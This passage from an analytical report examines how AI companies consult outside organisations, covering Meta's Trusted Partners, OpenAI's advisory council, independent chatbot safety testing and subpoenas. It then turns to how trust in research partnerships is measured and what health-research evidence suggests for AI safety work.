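Since 2019, Google's Equitable AI Research Roundtable has brought company researchers together with outside specialists in fields such as education, law, criminal justice, economic development and disability studies. Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*, explain that a product team comes to the organisers with a question, such as which harms it should fix first. The organisers help the team prepare a presentation that shows members how the product works and any failures the team already knows about. Afterwards the team receives notes and sometimes a set of prompts for testing the model. Google pays the members, and they have no veto. The roundtable is not a formal part of the company's AI governance process, although that process sends some teams to it.

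Some teams asked members to approve methods of estimating users' demographic characteristics, so the teams could check whether a product worked equally well for different groups. The members said the deeper problem was whether people trusted a large technology company with such data, given how organisations had misused it before, and a more accurate estimate would not have solved that problem.

Smith-Loud and colleagues list the kinds of change a session may lead to, including more varied datasets and a decision to drop a harmful use, but do not name a product that changed. Nine of the 17 authors worked at Google and the rest at outside organisations, including some that took part, so the paper is not an independent assessment. The members are mostly professors and directors of research or policy. They may know a community very well, but no community elected them. The paper also suggests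 that members who come to trust Google could pass that trust on to their communities, who use its products. Members should be wary of that role, because seeing a few presentations does not equip them to vouch for a whole company.

### Meta's Trusted Partners

Meta's Trusted Partner programme gives outside organisations more control over what to raise. It covers posts on Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots, but it is large, and both Meta and its partners have published evidence about it. In February 2023 it had 465 partners in 122 countries, according to *Safety at Stake* (2023) by Internews, a nonprofit that supports independent media and is itself a partner. Partners use a special channel to report death threats, hacked accounts, incitement to violence and similar dangers. The channel matters most where Meta's automated systems do not handle the local language well. Meta does not pay partners,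 even though its policy on misinformation that could cause imminent harm relies on their judgement.

Internews had complained about slow replies since 2019. Meta agreed to review the programme jointly but withdrew in 2022, so Internews gathered evidence from 24 partners on its own. It already knew these partners; Meta keeps the list of partners private and declined to tell them about the review. Frustrated partners may also have been more willing to take part.

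Almost all the partners Internews interviewed had waited more than a month for at least one reply from Meta. Internews itself waited 232 days for a response to a report about hate speech and incitement against LGBT people, and Meta decided that the posts broke no rules. Ukrainian partners usually heard back within 72 hours after the Russian invasion, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months during the Tigray war. Two partners had given up reporting. Others messaged Meta employees they knew personally and got much better service. Trust between individuals kept the programme working for these partners but didn't help those without such contacts.

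Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*, which the company updated in February 2025, gives a very different impression.

| Meta's global figures | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items partners reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Items sent to the policy team | Over 40 | Over 600 |

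Both accounts could be accurate. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and by Meta's count, 31% took more than five days in the quarter when Internews sent the report that waited 232 days. Meta also measures the time to a final response, so a report that never received one may not affect the median. The company breaks its figures down by region, so Ukraine and Ethiopia are counted separately, but Ethiopia is grouped with the rest of Africa.

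Meta had refused to give Internews data on response times, but it published these figures after a recommendation in December 2023 from its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions. The board had examined a video of people in Haiti trying to break into a police cell that held a suspected gang member. Meta took eight days to remove the video after a partner reported it. Meta has undertaken to answer the board's recommendations publicly, which it never promised its partners, and in this case that formal duty to reply achieved more than several years of cooperation.

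### Current work on mental health and child safety

OpenAI formed a council of researchers and clinicians in October 2025 to advise on users' mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promises recurring meetings but keeps all decisions for itself. Some members had already advised the company informally on parental controls, helping it choose which to build first and influencing the wording of alerts to parents whose child seems to be in distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI also credits the council with help on a planned feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact.

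The council had a harder test in January 2026, when OpenAI told it that ChatGPT would soon offer erotic conversations to adults. *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times and based partly on anonymous sources, describes the members as unanimous and furious. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would gain access to the erotic conversations. At one point the company's age-prediction system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that it trained its models not to encourage exclusive relationships. It also had a plan to monitor long-term effects.

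In March the company shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those who pushed back, but heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. The council was able to object before release, which is a good reason to have one. It is unclear whether its objection would have been enough without the investors' criticism.

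Anthropic uses outside organisations more directly in its product. When a small AI model detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm in a conversation with Claude, the company's chatbot, a banner shows the user where to find help. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts. Anthropic has also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Opus 4.1 in 56%. Both models are now old, and the company does not attribute the improvement to the association.

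In April 2026, Google added a simpler way to call, text or chat with a crisis line to Gemini, the chatbot built on Google DeepMind's models. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say in *An update on our mental health work* that clinical experts helped develop Gemini's redesigned help panel, but they do not name an organisation that did so. They also announce $30 million over three years for crisis lines. KQED reported in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* that people were suing Google and OpenAI at the time over chatbots that had allegedly led users to harm themselves. The lawsuits may have contributed as much to the change as the experts did.

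None of these companies' announcements names a disability organisation as a partner. Crisis lines also don't suit everyone. Before a workshop in March 2026, people with experience of suicide and self-harm told the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and rights groups, that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will. Emergency visits can also be dangerous for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. A company that measured only how often its chatbot showed a helpline number would miss both problems.

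### The Partnership on AI and Access Now

That workshop brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's offices in New York, including staff from AI companies and mental health organisations, as well as people with lived experience. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes how the partnership had consulted participants for months beforehand. People could use what they heard but could not name the speaker without consent, which probably made company staff more candid.

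The organisers had also limited the agenda, leaving out external oversight of the companies and not focusing on enforcement or liability. They concentrated on English and on the United States because most prominent companies are American. However, 73% of people who die by suicide live in low- and middle-income countries. These were practical choices for a two-day meeting, but they set aside the questions that would have mattered most to someone whose main demand was an independent regulator, or who lived in Kenya.

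Access Now, an international digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the partnership had not persuaded its member companies to consult rights groups systematically. Access Now also wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it recognised that the partnership would never take that position. This second reason would have remained even if the companies had behaved better, because an organisation that wants to ban a product gains little from a body that needs agreement from the companies selling it.

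### Independence and capture

An outside body is captured when it comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Money can cause this, but so can access. An adviser who sees products before anyone else may soften a criticism to keep that access, perhaps without noticing.

Contracts for testing can restrict what an organisation may say. OpenAI pays members of its red-teaming network for the projects they join, but often requires confidentiality. An eating disorder charity that tested a model under these terms might find that the model gives dangerous advice and be unable to warn its members. The charity should insist on an exception for serious dangers that the company has not fixed by an agreed date.

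Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, has been OpenAI's partner, critic and political ally. The two organisations made their first agreement in January 2024 (Kelly, 2024, *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education*). In October 2025 Common Sense rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teenagers, and a month later rated it "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. In January 2026 the two merged their competing proposals for a Californian ballot measure on children's AI safety (Common Sense Media, 2026). Common Sense then set up a testing body, the Youth AI Safety Institute. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though Common Sense Media says the institute has complete editorial independence.

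*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to stop marketing its new teenage version. Testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before that version launched and half after. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance which mental health prompts called for a crisis referral. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give one in more than a quarter of those cases.

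OpenAI had no say over the findings, but its check of a draft for factual errors was useful. The institute had linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on each, and received no alerts. OpenAI explained that alerts start only about three hours after accounts are linked. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) includes OpenAI's explanation but not the number of accounts in each group, so the result is weaker than it first appears. The finding about failed referrals does not depend on this result.

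Funding from the OpenAI Foundation evidently did not buy a favourable rating. But the institute also has money from several investors and a family foundation, and a small charity with only one large funder would find it much harder to publish such a result.

### Subpoenas, grants and dismissals

A company's conduct elsewhere can also affect whether organisations want to work with it. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small AI policy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home during dinner. The subpoena was for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

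Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to want to know who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers. Encode denied that Musk funded it. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in whether a competitor was behind its critics, but it could have covered that with a request about funding, without asking for a campaigner's private messages about legislation. A senior OpenAI employee publicly criticised the subpoenas.

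A subpoena could harm a charity even if it had done nothing wrong, because its emails with researchers might identify members. Partners can reduce the risk by keeping names and medical details out of their correspondence and deleting files on an agreed date. Once a subpoena arrives, it is generally too late to delete anything it covers.

OpenAI also announced a $50 million fund for community organisations in 2025, and in December its foundation chose 208 groups to share $40.5 million. The company presented the money as help for communities adapting to AI, and recipients could spend it as they wished. Like other company money, the grants may make recipients hesitate to criticise OpenAI, and the large number of recipients makes this more of a concern.

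Friendly staff inside a company cannot always protect a relationship. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. A laboratory researcher can promise to argue a charity's case, but only someone with authority over the product can promise early access, a published reply or permission to discuss the charity's findings.

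### Review by public bodies

Public bodies sometimes have to answer the people they consult. An American federal agency making a regulation, for example, generally has to respond to significant public comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it does not. A tenants' union that objects to a rule on automated screening can therefore force the agency to give a reason, but the union has no comparable power over a company that sells the screening software.

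Reviewers of expert reports have less power. More than 30 countries backed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. Civil society organisations reviewed it before publication, but most were policy and research institutes, and few if any were membership groups run by people harmed by AI systems. An institute may understand those people's situation and argue for them well, but they cannot replace its director if it misrepresents them.

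The report's subject partly explains this, since it concentrates on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But it also covers harms such as sexual deepfakes and emotional dependence on chatbots, on which survivors' groups and the Human Line Project would have had something to add. Inviting them to review a finished draft would only partly help, because the writers will already have chosen the chapters and the evidence. Membership groups would have more influence if the writers consulted them on the outline.

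The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts, together with the authors' responses. If an AI report did the same, a disability group could see whether the writers had rejected its comment, misunderstood it or run out of space.

### The charge of participation-washing

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues argue that people already take part in machine learning, mostly without power or pay. Anyone who has picked out traffic lights to prove that they are human may have labelled images for a company. Others take part by answering questions in a workshop. A few share power over the system through lasting relationships, which Sloane and colleagues call participation as justice. When companies call all of this participation, they can take credit for sharing power when they have only held a workshop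 or collected free labour. Sloane and colleagues ask companies to recognise participation as work, adapt it to each setting and keep a record of failures so that others can learn from them.

Meta's programme is open to much of this criticism because its partners do skilled and sometimes dangerous work without pay. Google's roundtable does better, since it pays its members and has lasted for years, but it gives them no power over a product. Smith-Loud and colleagues say so plainly, though the subtitle of their paper refers to "community-based decision making". OpenAI also stated from the start that its council would only advise. A consultation is not participation-washing if the company is honest about what members can change.

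Companies usually exaggerate their advisers' power to earn credit. Twitter's leaders did it for a different purpose, and made volunteers look responsible for decisions they had never been able to make. A public description of what a council can and cannot do, agreed before its first meeting, would give members evidence to rebut such claims.

The charge can also be too sweeping. Rewording an alert to parents does not redistribute power, but a frightened parent may respond better to the new wording. An organisation can accept a role for the sake of such improvements, as long as it knows the role is purely advisory. The best evidence of the advice's effect would be a published list of what members advised and what the company did in response. Companies will object that this would reveal their plans, but they could publish the list after the product is released.

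### Whether trust can keep up with releases

Even an honest and well-paid arrangement may be too slow to keep up with AI companies, which can replace a model several times a year. Ehsan's team spent months doing free work before the cancer specialists let them in, and Te Hiku Media drew on decades of broadcasting. By the time a charity trusts a research team enough to share its members' transcripts, the chatbot in those transcripts may no longer be in use.

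Supporters of long partnerships reply that the relationship has to exist before the release. This makes sense, because a charity then does not have to get to know the researchers again every time a company updates its chatbot. A test can also outlast the model that inspired it, as DelusionEval did.

Common Sense Media's dealings with OpenAI are a good test of this reply. The two had worked together for two and a half years when OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, but this did not give Common Sense Media early access. Its *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that the organisation had not yet been able to test the product. The rating came out on 8 October, 51 days after the announcement.

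Preparation helped more, because the institute had run its whole set of tests on the ordinary version of ChatGPT in July and early August and could repeat the same prompts after the launch to compare the results. This required teenage accounts, psychiatrists and a scoring method, none of which depended on OpenAI's goodwill. However, OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the testers could not separate the effect of such a change from that of the new settings.

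OpenAI's own council supports the reply more strongly. Its members heard about the erotic feature before release because they were already meeting the company, and a group formed afterwards could only have complained. The two cases suggest that an earlier relationship makes timely advice possible but does not guarantee it. A written commitment would be more reliable. For example, the company could promise to give named testers any product for teenagers four weeks before launch and to answer their findings before it goes ahead.

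A four-week wait could leave users at greater risk if the new product is safer than the old one, as newer models generally were in DelusionEval. The commitment should therefore let companies release urgent safety fixes immediately, with testing afterwards. Small organisations cannot keep up with every company, but they could work through a shared testing body. Crisis Text Line, a free mental health service, does this by helping to set the Youth AI Safety Institute's standards on suicide, self-harm and emotional manipulation. Common Sense Media's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* points out that distress can build up indirectly over a conversation. People who answer crisis messages every day can put that knowledge into a test once, and others can then run it on each new model.

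### Ending a relationship well

Most standing arrangements end eventually, because a budget runs out, a company changes hands or the two sides stop agreeing. Twitter gave its council less than an hour's notice. Some of Meta's partners stopped sending reports, which was understandable, but Meta could easily have missed the reason. Access Now handled its departure better by publishing its reasons, acknowledging what it had learned and explaining what it would do instead.

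The two sides can agree on the ending while they are still on good terms:

- Either side gives at least a month's notice and offers a final meeting.
- The company provides a written list of the advice it received and what it did about each item.
- Both sides correct false public claims about the other's role, including after the arrangement ends.
- Members may explain publicly why they left, without revealing anybody's personal information.
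- The company names someone who will still take urgent reports.

A company can ignore such terms, particularly under a new owner, unless they are in a contract. The terms also commit the outside organisation. If it leaves, it should tell its members promptly, because some may still be sending it reports, expecting it to pass them on.

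## How trust is measured and whether it improves results

Before a charity and a research team renew an agreement, both want to know how much they trust each other and whether that trust has improved the research. Public health researchers have studied these questions for longer than AI researchers have, so most of the measures and evidence come from public health.

### Questionnaires

Engage for Equity is a long-running American programme that studies partnerships between universities and communities. Wallerstein, Oetzel and colleagues (2020), in *Engage for Equity*, trace it back to 2006, when the University of New Mexico and the University of Washington began looking for the working habits that lead to good results. Engage for Equity's *Partnership Data Report* (2018), a template for giving partnerships their own survey results, lists three statements about trust. Respondents rate each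 on a seven-point scale of agreement:

- "I trust the decisions others make about issues that are important to our projects."
- "I can rely on the people that I work with on this project."
- "People in this partnership have a lot of confidence in one another."

People answer such statements consistently. *Impact of Participatory Health Research* (Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues, 2018) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for a similar set of four statements. Alpha normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely people's answers to the items in a scale are related.

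But consistent answers can still leave out whom a person trusts and with what. In Baier's account, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and these statements specify neither B nor C. A member of the eating disorder charity might trust the charity's coordinator completely, the doctoral student a little and the student's professor not at all. She might also let the student read her transcript but not keep it. On the scale, she has to combine all of this into one number. It would be more useful to ask whether she would let the team keep her transcript after the study ends.

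Another remedy is to ask each person about every other person, as researchers do when mapping a social network. Gilfoyle, MacFarlane and Salsberg point out in *Conceptualising, operationalising, and measuring trust in participatory health research networks* (2022) that partnerships are networks, but their preliminary searches found no work that combined trust, participatory research and network methods.

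Some questionnaires cover trustworthiness rather than trust. *Tools for assessing health research partnership outcomes and impacts* (2023), a systematic review, lists a Scale of Perceived Trustworthiness, on which people rate their research partners. People can rate only what they perceive, so they may miss careless file storage that an outside security check might find before any files leaked.

Rating the parts of trust separately can show partners differences that a single score would hide. In *Community-engaged research in HIV implementation science* (2026), community and academic partners on HIV projects rated 12 components of trust. Both groups gave their highest ratings to truthfulness and valuing differences, and their lowest to dependability and mutual benefit. Community partners who rated any component higher also tended to give higher ratings to all six principles of engagement,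 such as learning from each other, but among academics this was true of only four components. Community partners may have been rating everything according to one general impression.

Small changes in a survey's wording can also affect whose experience it measures. Oetzel, Boursaw and colleagues (2025), in *A short pragmatic tool for evaluating community engagement*, cut the Engage for Equity survey from 93 items to 30 so that partnerships could use it every year. Thirteen academics and eight community partners rated the items on importance and whether they could lead to action. The shorter form saves the charity's staff time. However, the team also changed many items from "I" to "we", so a member who feels ignored now has to answer for a group that may be content.

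People can give different answers about an organisation's promises and its conduct. *What does it take to support community-engaged research in an academic medical center?* (2026) describes a survey of 85 people, most of them from communities that deal with the institution. When respondents were asked about its stated commitment to health equity, 48.2% chose "always" or "almost always", compared with 41.2% when they were asked about its actions. A charity could ask its members the same two questions about an AI company.

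### Six types of trust

Engage for Equity also sorts trust into types. People in a trust deficit expect the worst of each other, and those with neutral trust are still getting acquainted. Role-based trust depends on someone's title, and functional trust on a shared task. Proxy trust arises when someone the community already trusts has vouched for the newcomer. Partners with reflective trust can discuss mistakes and disagreements openly.

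A companion paper, also called *Engage for Equity* (2020), compared these types with survey scores on measures such as influence, participation and working well together. Partnerships with reflective or proxy trust scored higher than the rest. The proxy trust result is encouraging for anyone working through an intermediary, as the researchers did with the Human Line Project. The paper recommends regularly checking a partnership's trust type as a sign of how well it is working. This may help the partners, but it cannot show that trust improves a partnership, because the paper validated the types by their link with signs of a good partnership.

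The types at least allow for trust to change. Gilfoyle, MacFarlane and colleagues (2023) complain in *Understanding the evolution of trust in a participatory health research partnership* that researchers still tend to treat trust as either present or absent.

### Interviews and behaviour

Interviews can reveal when a high trust score is a bad sign. *A realist evaluation of community-based participatory research* (Jagosh, Bush and colleagues, 2015) includes an interview with an academic who compared two neighbourhoods. People in the first arrived with what one of them called "earned scepticism", which the academic thought had made the partnership strong. People in the second would have scored higher on a trust scale, as they had no bad experience of research and thought the academics were great. The academic worried that someone who did not care about them could easily take advantage of them.

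Researchers can also measure trust by observing what people do. The review *Community-based participatory research* (2025) lists a community's continued willingness to do research as one sign of a good partnership. Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, since a community member who hands over a transcript is taking a risk. But people can take such risks for reasons other than trust.

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
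|---|---|---|
| Trust scale | "I can rely on the people that I work with on this project" | Whom the person trusts, with what, and whether the trust is deserved |
| Commitment to continue | "This project is likely to continue forward after this funding is over" | Whether the partners actually continue |
| Interview | What happened the last time you disagreed? | People who have left, and criticism that people won't voice to a researcher |
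| Data shared | The proportion of members who hand over a transcript when asked | Members who share because they need the payment |
| Members retained | The proportion who attend the last session | Members who trust the team but are ill, busy or tired |
| Return for a second project | The charity signs another agreement | A charity that returns because it has no other source of money |

A partnership could combine several of these measures with little extra work. If the charity's director gives the research team the highest trust rating but half the members withdraw their transcripts, the partners should find out why.

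### What the health studies found

Jagosh and colleagues offer the most detailed account of how trust might produce results. They use realist evaluation, which asks what works, for whom and in what circumstances by dividing events into a context, a mechanism (how people respond to what a project offers them) and an outcome, which then becomes part of the next context. In one case, a doctor in training went to a community group's meetings for three years, telling its members that she had nothing to offer yet. After she qualified, the group's director phoned the director of a sister agency that worked on asthma and said the doctor could be trusted. The agency welcomed her immediately, so the trust she had earned from one group became part of the context for her work with another.

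The interviewees credited long partnerships with much larger results. One partnership persuaded a state health department to change how it paid for cancer screening, and another became a non-profit agency. Jagosh and colleagues conclude that trust keeps partnerships going, and that lasting partnerships produce unplanned benefits.

Jagosh and colleagues had a small and favourable sample. They started with 23 partnerships from an earlier review of published research. Three were no longer active, seven did not reply and two declined, which left 11 partnerships and 24 interviewees. Fourteen interviewees were academics, who had recommended the community members. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about partnerships that broke up. Their theory is also hard to disprove, because trust can count as a context, a mechanism or an outcome.

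A larger 2018 study by Oetzel and colleagues covered 200 federally funded projects. Lead researchers described their partnerships, and 450 people, including partners the lead researchers named, rated the partnerships. The study combined trust with six related scales, such as respect and leadership, into one measure of relationships. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with synergy, the ability to work together effectively, and 0.38 with long-range outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

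The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the two scales partly measure the same thing. The relationship items covered whether people worked together to resolve disagreements, and the synergy items covered whether they worked together as a team. The second figure depends on the partners' own opinion of whether their project had improved or would improve the community's health. Everyone answered at a single point in time, and a cheerful respondent might have rated everything highly. The study averaged the answers within each project, which could hide one very unhappy partner.

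Community partners received 36% of project money on average. Their share had almost no correlation with long-range outcomes (0.09), while shared control over hiring and resources correlated modestly with them (0.24). This fits Arnstein's argument that power matters more than being included, though the difference between the two correlations is small.

A later survey by Wallerstein and colleagues repeated the approach, inviting 384 projects and analysing 179. Thirteen lead researchers dropped out because they had no community partners who could answer. The others could nominate up to four community partners, and were unlikely to choose one who had left in anger. The programme then randomly assigned 39 partnerships to an offer of two-day workshops on reflecting together, which 25 accepted, and 30 to similar materials online. The 2020 paper describes the trial's design but does not report its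 results. The trial compares two ways of helping existing partnerships and has no group without a partnership.

The best evidence on results comes from controlled studies of community engagement, although they did not set out to test trust. *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups* (O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) pooled 131 studies of programmes on matters such as smoking, diet and breastfeeding. It measured effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. For health behaviour, *d* was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.40. If results follow a bell curve, the average person in a programme did better than about 63% of the comparison group. For measures of health such as weight or blood pressure, *d* was 0.16.

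Most of these studies compared a programme that involved the community with something different, such as a waiting list or ordinary care, so the benefit may have come from the programme as a whole rather than from involving the community. Community involvement was the only difference in just 13 studies, for example when the same healthy eating course was taught by a peer in one group and a professional in the other. Their pooled effect was 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 in the other studies. This suggests that involving the community does help. But it is puzzling that whole programmes did not have a larger effect than a change of teacher, and 13 studies are too few to explain why.

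Sharing decisions did not produce the largest effect.

| Community's role | Effect on health behaviour (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Average participants per study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the health need | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 17 | 1,067 |
| Collaborated on the design | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 | 16 | 1,925 |
| Gave opinions on the design | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 | 27 | 849 |
| Delivered the programme | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 38 | 310 |

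The differences could be due to chance. Programmes delivered by community members were also smaller and probably more intensive. Still, the results do not support the idea that more power for the community means better health, at least over the short periods most studies covered. Only 20 studies measured behaviour again later, and their pooled effect was 0.09, with an interval that included zero. The right time to measure is not obvious. *Searching for the Impact of Participation in Health and Health Research* (2018) points out that a programme run by local people can gradually merge into the informal help neighbours give one another.

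O'Mara-Eves and colleagues did their main searches in 2011, and 86% of the studies came from the United States. They argue that a few newer ones could hardly change an average based on more than 100 studies. Their argument is reasonable for the average, but newer studies could add evidence about which kinds of engagement work.

A smaller review, *Exploring the role of community engagement in improving the health of disadvantaged populations* (2015), found positive results in 21 of 24 studies and attributed them partly to real power-sharing. But only ten of the studies (42%) had achieved a high level of engagement, so at least 11 of the positive results came from studies that had not.

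### Partnerships that last

Studies of trust mostly cover partnerships that have survived. In the later Engage for Equity survey, the average partnership was six years old, more than twice the length of the average project. Oetzel and colleagues describe another questionnaire whose developers surveyed 55 "successful" partnerships that had all lasted more than six years. Such a sample can show what long partnerships have in common, but not whether failed ones had the same features.

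Success can also create trust. Partners who have just won a change in the law will probably think well of each other, and partners whose project failed may look for someone to blame.

An invented example shows how far these two problems can distort a survey. Suppose 100 partnerships start with the same level of trust, and luck alone, such as whether the necessary data exists, decides which 40 get a useful result. Success then makes partners trust each other more, and failure makes them more likely to give up. A few years later, a researcher surveys every partnership that is still running.

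| Invented figures | Useful result | No useful result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still running, high trust | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| Still running, low trust | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Ended before the survey | 4 | 40 | 9% |
| **All partnerships** | **40** | **60** | **40%** |

The researcher finds that partnerships with high trust succeeded more than three times as often as the others, although trust caused none of the successes. The survey also overstates how often partnerships succeed, because 36 of the 56 surviving partnerships succeeded (64%), compared with 40 of the original 100. If the researcher interviewed only the 36 survivors with a useful result, 32 would report high trust, and there would be no failures to compare them with.

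Real partnerships differ from this in some respects, and trust may well have caused some of their success, but a single survey could not show whether it did. Researchers would need to measure trust at the start, before anyone knows the results, and then follow every partnership, including those that end. Even then, something else might explain both the trust and the success. A generous grant, for instance, lets a team keep the same staff for years, which would help the friendships as well as the work.

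### What exists for AI

Research on participation in AI has mostly measured how much participation there is. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 papers that used participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
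| Influence the model, such as its inputs or what it optimises | 8 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects, while only six projects found them through an established relationship with a community. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing.

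These papers described themselves as participatory, so AI projects in general probably share even fewer decisions. The figures also predate most work on chatbots. Delgado and colleagues did not measure trust or test whether projects that shared more decisions built better systems. But if most projects meet people only once, few can provide evidence about sustained engagement.

Safety research has a similar gap. The Stanford study of chat logs, DisaBench and STELA all drew on people's experience of harm, but none had a second team do the same work without those people for comparison. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution had a comparison model, but its participants had no continuing relationship with the researchers.

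To test whether working with a partner helps, a study could give two teams the same chatbot and the same number of hours. One team would work with an eating disorder charity, and the other would rely on published research and paid raters. People from a different eating disorder group would then judge the failures each team found, without knowing which team had found them. To test whether trust helps, a funder could recruit 20 willing charities and randomly choose ten to spend six months getting to know their researchers before the work began. The other ten would start immediately under a detailed contract. Twenty charities would be too few to detect a small benefit, but the study would at least include the partnerships that failed.

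### How far the health evidence applies to AI

Some lessons from health research apply directly to AI safety research. People need to understand what researchers will do with the blood samples or transcripts they provide. In both fields, the university usually holds the grant and employs the staff, and its researchers write the paper, so a community partner may be reluctant to complain.

A health programme often serves one town or clinic, where researchers can find the people it affects and visit them again a year later, but a chatbot's users may live anywhere and have never met. Health research on people usually needs approval from an ethics board. In about a quarter of the projects that Oetzel and colleagues surveyed in 2018, a tribal government, health board or similar body gave final approval for the community. A company that tests its own chatbot may need no outside approval, and its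 users have no body like a tribal government that could ask for it.

Health researchers also have more practice working with communities. Russo and colleagues note that such work is common in public health, whereas most quantitative researchers have few opportunities to meet practitioners. A machine learning group on its first partnership may therefore get worse results than the average for experienced health teams.

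Long trials are also difficult because a chatbot will probably change during one, whereas a breastfeeding course can stay much the same. The outcome is harder to agree on too. Two people can usually agree on whether someone has stopped smoking, but the paired raters in DisaBench disagreed about more than a quarter of the replies.

The effects in the meta-analysis were largest when community members delivered a programme to people like themselves. A mother who trusts her neighbour may take her advice on breastfeeding, which achieves the programme's aim. In safety research, it is usually a company that has to change, and a charity and a university cannot retrain the company's model, however much they trust each other. The closest parallel is in collecting evidence, where a person who has been through the same experience can persuade others to describe what happened to them.
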